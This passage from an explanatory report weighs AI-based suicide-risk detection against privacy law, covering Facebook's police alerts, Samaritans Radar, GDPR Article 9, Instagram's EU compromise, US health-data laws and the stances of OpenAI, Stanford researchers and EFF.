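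Facebook did not say how many of those were real emergencies. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reports that the company refused to share how accurate the system was, and quotes a critic who feared that the system might suppress frank talk about suicide. Advisory Board (2019) summarises a New York Times review of four police reports, which suggested that the programme did not always work as intended, though four reports cannot show how often it failed.

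A welfare check can do harm. A presentation from the National Academies, an American scientific body, lists forced entry without a warrant, detention, involuntary treatment, trauma and an increased risk of suicide among the possible harms. It also notes a lack of data on the safety and outcomes of checks. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* quotes Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, who count 1,362 people with mental health issues killed by American police between 2015 and August 2020, 23% of all police killings in that time. The figure covers every kind of encounter, so it doesn't give the risk of a check requested by a platform, but it does show why a false alarm that sends armed officers is far worse than one that displays a phone number.

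School monitoring software scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff to possible self-harm. Pupils often can't choose another account, so their consent means less than an adult's. RAND's 2023 report *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* found little evidence about the software's benefits or harms.

### Nine days of Samaritans Radar

Samaritans Radar let Twitter users sign up for an email alert whenever an account they followed posted a tweet containing certain phrases. According to Samaritans, the charity launched it on 29 October 2014, suspended it on 7 November after protests, closed it permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data. Critics objected that the people monitored had not consented, that they might censor themselves on a site where they found support, and that bullies could use the alerts to choose when to attack. BBC's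 *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* quotes a data protection specialist who thought the charity had not adequately assessed the effect on privacy.

The ICO concluded that the service risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law, though it knew of no complaint that anyone had suffered damage. It also cited press figures that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, and questioned whether such a low success rate could be fair to the people flagged. An operator of a psychosis detector like the one in the earlier calculation could face the same question, because with a 1% weekly rate of false alarms, only 5.3% of its alerts were correct.

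### What data-protection law says

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines health data to include information that reveals a person's mental health. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the article can cover data that reveal something sensitive only by inference. A running total of the times a user's messages were flagged as suicidal probably falls under the article.

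The GDPR's exceptions are hard to apply to live monitoring. One is explicit consent. Another allows processing to protect a person's vital interests, but only if they are physically or legally incapable of consenting, which someone typing to a chatbot usually isn't. A third covers substantial public interest and needs a basis in EU or national law. The GDPR also gives people a right to see their data and restricts significant decisions made by software alone.

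Facebook tested these rules in 2019, when it approached Ireland's Data Protection Commission with a plan to bring its alerts to Europe. Facebook would identify users at risk and notify police or voluntary groups. The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021) reports that the plan was on hold and that the regulator had questioned its legal basis and safeguards and suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities. In GDPR Report's *European privacy laws to blame for continued self harm content says Instagram* (2020), Instagram's European policy head said the doubt was whether the technology made "a judgement on someone's mental health". The company believed that the public interest justified using it.

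In *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, Mosseri (2020) announced a compromise in which Instagram's software in the EU would hide or remove harmful posts but would not send them to reviewers who could call for help. Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK* attributes the lack of human review to GDPR concerns. In April 2022, after talks with the UK's health department and data regulator, Instagram added human review in the UK but not in the EU. The UK had kept almost the same regulation after leaving the EU, so the regulation's wording alone can't explain the difference. UK law has a specific condition for safeguarding people at risk, which may have helped.

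Mosseri argued that the restriction had a downside. In the United States, the company's software had found more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations or emergency services between August and October 2020. That figure does not measure how many lives the referrals saved.

American law has no single equivalent. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers clinicians, insurers and their contractors. It generally doesn't cover consumer chatbots, although Kwesi and colleagues note that many users think it protects them. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 goes further by including inferences drawn from non-health information in its definition of health data. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it is necessary for a service the consumer requested. Sharing the data requires separate consent. Nevada has a similar law, and California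 lets people limit some uses of sensitive information, including health information.

These rules are in tension with the laws that require chatbots to respond to suicidal users. California's companion chatbot law requires operators to refer such users to a crisis service, while a health-data law may restrict the records that a long-term monitor needs. The easiest way for an operator to comply with both is to check each message separately and store nothing, so the laws together encourage a detector that misses slow rises. It is debatable whether a long-term monitor is "necessary" to a chatbot service, so explicit consent is the safer basis for running one.

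### Where the main groups stand

CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI cites users' privacy as its reason for not automatically referring self-harm cases to the police. For teenagers, OpenAI says it will share only what parents or emergency responders need to keep the teenager safe.

Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes proposals from the Stanford researchers who studied 19 logs. They propose filters that flag harmful use, common standards for flagging sensitive conversations, and clear rules for escalating a crisis, but acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle. Moore and colleagues also suggest exploring whether crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation directly. A stranger would then read the chat, but relatives and police would not have to learn of it.

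Clinicians have long made a similar compromise. They keep what patients tell them confidential, with exceptions for serious danger, and can explain those exceptions before a patient discloses anything. Morrin and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably infer a mental state from a transcript, which is a reason for chatbot companies to make their own exceptions to confidentiality narrow.

Privacy organisations have mostly objected to how companies and courts handle the data, rather than to crisis help. EFF objected that the preservation order covered millions of people without a reasonable basis for expecting evidence from them. A monitor that kept every user's full history in case one of them fell ill would invite the same complaint. EFF would have much less to object to if the monitor kept only two numbers, with the user's consent.
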